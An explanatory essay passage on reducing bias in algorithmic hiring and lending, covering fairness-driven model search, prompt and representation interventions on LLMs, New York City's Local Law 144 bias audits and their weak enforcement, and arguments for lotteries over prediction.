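The search is worthwhile because models with similar accuracy can accept different people. When Li and colleagues had each of their two models pick the half of the interviewed applicants it rated higher, 61% of the picks overlapped. Among applicants picked by only one model, 8% of the standard model's picks and 11% of the exploring model's were hired, and the team found no significant difference overall. Yet across all applicants, the two models produced very different shares of Black and Hispanic interviewees.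 In the fintech audit, two credit models distinguished defaulters from repayers almost equally well but would have approved different numbers of women.

When developers search many models for a fair one, they can choose a model that only looks fairer because of measurement error. Suppose they train 100 models, and in each of them group B's true pass rate is 75% of group A's. They measure that ratio on a sample, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured ratio will be about 88%, above the regulators' 80% mark, although that model is no fairer than the rest. This is another example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and the remedy is to measure the chosen model again on fresh data. Models tested on the same applicants share some of their errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

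Any fault in the label also distorts the search, so in the promotion example a company that insisted on equal accuracy would discard the fairer model. Searching works best for lenders, which can use repayment as the label, but federal regulators have just removed much of their legal reason to search.

### Changing a language model

An employer that uses an LLM usually has no label to replace, but it can rewrite the prompt. In the lending experiments, however, instructions to be fair narrowed the gap in one model and widened it in another.

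In hiring, the fairness statement and the request for reasons that Gerszberg and colleagues tried were no more reliable. They worked best on pay, where the models favoured men. When deciding whom to hire, the models favoured women, and with one of these prompts LLaMA 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man.

The researchers score bias as one minus a p-value, which makes the size of any improvement hard to judge. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model treated both groups alike. A tiny gap across thousands of résumés can therefore score as high as a large gap across a few. The score measures how sure one can be that a gap exists, not how much it would harm an applicant.

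The alternative is to change the model's internal calculations. An LLM represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers. Researchers can feed it pairs of applications that differ only in race, find the direction u in which the lists differ on average, and remove that component from each list h:

h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u has length 1.

Later steps of the calculation can then no longer use that direction. Interventions on internal representations do not depend on whether the model follows an instruction. The one Cook and Kazinnik tested in 2025 reduced racial gaps in lending by a third on average. That result is more dependable than what the prompts achieved, but two thirds of the gap remained, and the two studies are not directly comparable because they differ in models, tasks and measures.

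Removing a direction has the same weakness as deleting the group column from a spreadsheet. A college or postcode can carry the same information in another direction. Removing a direction also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a model over the internet does not have.

### Requiring outside audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The central figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's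 ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and this gap can change the result. If another 20 women in the example had not stated their sex and the tool had rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.67.

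For tools that score candidates, the legal test uses the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers hire half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. That group's impact ratio at the median is 0.85, which looks acceptable. If the employer interviews only the top 4.5% of applicants, the ratio falls to 0.66.

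Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies can use the same software and only one may be covered. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other employers broke the law, use no such tool, or decided that theirs falls outside the definition.

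Employers have a financial incentive not to publish poor audit results. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing could help applicants bring a far more expensive discrimination case. This may be why nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 problems in 32 companies' published audits, after the department had reviewed the same audits and found one. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling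 of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The city has since passed another law, New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders research into how such tools affect employees.

The largest gap in the law is that nobody has to show that a tool works, and better enforcement would not fill it. Narayanan knows of no hiring-software vendor that has allowed an independent validity audit, which would check whether the scores predict job performance. Journalists who tested the video-interview tool Retorio found that adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised the candidate's score considerably. A tool like that could pass a bias audit if bookshelves were equally common in every group. As a partial exception to this lack of testing, Avery and colleagues compared interview scores with candidates' later jobs.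 Their results suggest that some tools would pass a validity audit.

### Not automating the decision

Wang and colleagues argue that organisations often should not use predictive models at all to make decisions about people. They examined eight widely used systems, including HireVue for job applicants and Upstart for borrowers, against seven objections. Some are familiar, such as poor labels, missing outcomes and gaming. Others are that a correct prediction may not show which action would help, and that many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. People also need a way to challenge mistakes, but explanations and appeals take staff time, which uses up the savings that made automation attractive.

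They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate until developers justify them, instead of critics having to prove harm each time. They offer 27 questions for developers to answer before deployment.

The evidence is uneven. For Velogica, which assesses applicants for life insurance, all seven entries rest on evidence from related systems or on the researchers' own analysis, partly because its developer discloses so little. The case for putting the burden of proof on developers still holds, since they have the data that would settle the matter. Wang and colleagues also accept that the standard should vary, and they set a lower one for hiring than for pretrial detention because a job applicant can usually try another company with different criteria. That reason is weaker when many employers use the same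 vendor.

Critics of this position reply that people may make worse decisions than models do. In Li and colleagues' study, the applicants recruiters favoured most were no more likely to be hired after an interview than those they favoured least. Models also did better than people in Cowgill's field experiment and in the interview study by Avery and colleagues. For bail, Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors in which an algorithm could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

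Narayanan answers that such comparisons leave out whether the decision is justified. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents considered even short detention so harmful that, by their standards, no existing risk tool could identify people dangerous enough to detain. This is a strong point about jail, but it applies poorly to hiring and lending, where someone has to allocate jobs and lenders have to turn down some applicants.

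Wang and colleagues offer an alternative to models and human judgement, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. If the company in the promotion example could test who was good at the job, and had 400 places for its 800 good candidates, a lottery would give each group about 200 places. Ranking by predicted promotion would give all 400 to group A. Employers would also draw separately, so the same mistake would not shut anyone out everywhere.

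How much a lottery loses depends on how much information a ranking adds about the people who pass the minimum. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, a lottery among plausible applicants might have done about as well as the recruiters, whose preferences predicted almost nothing. It would probably have produced far fewer hires per interview than either model. The company's records could barely show whether those extra hires would also have been better workers, because the models had learned to predict the company's own hiring decisions.
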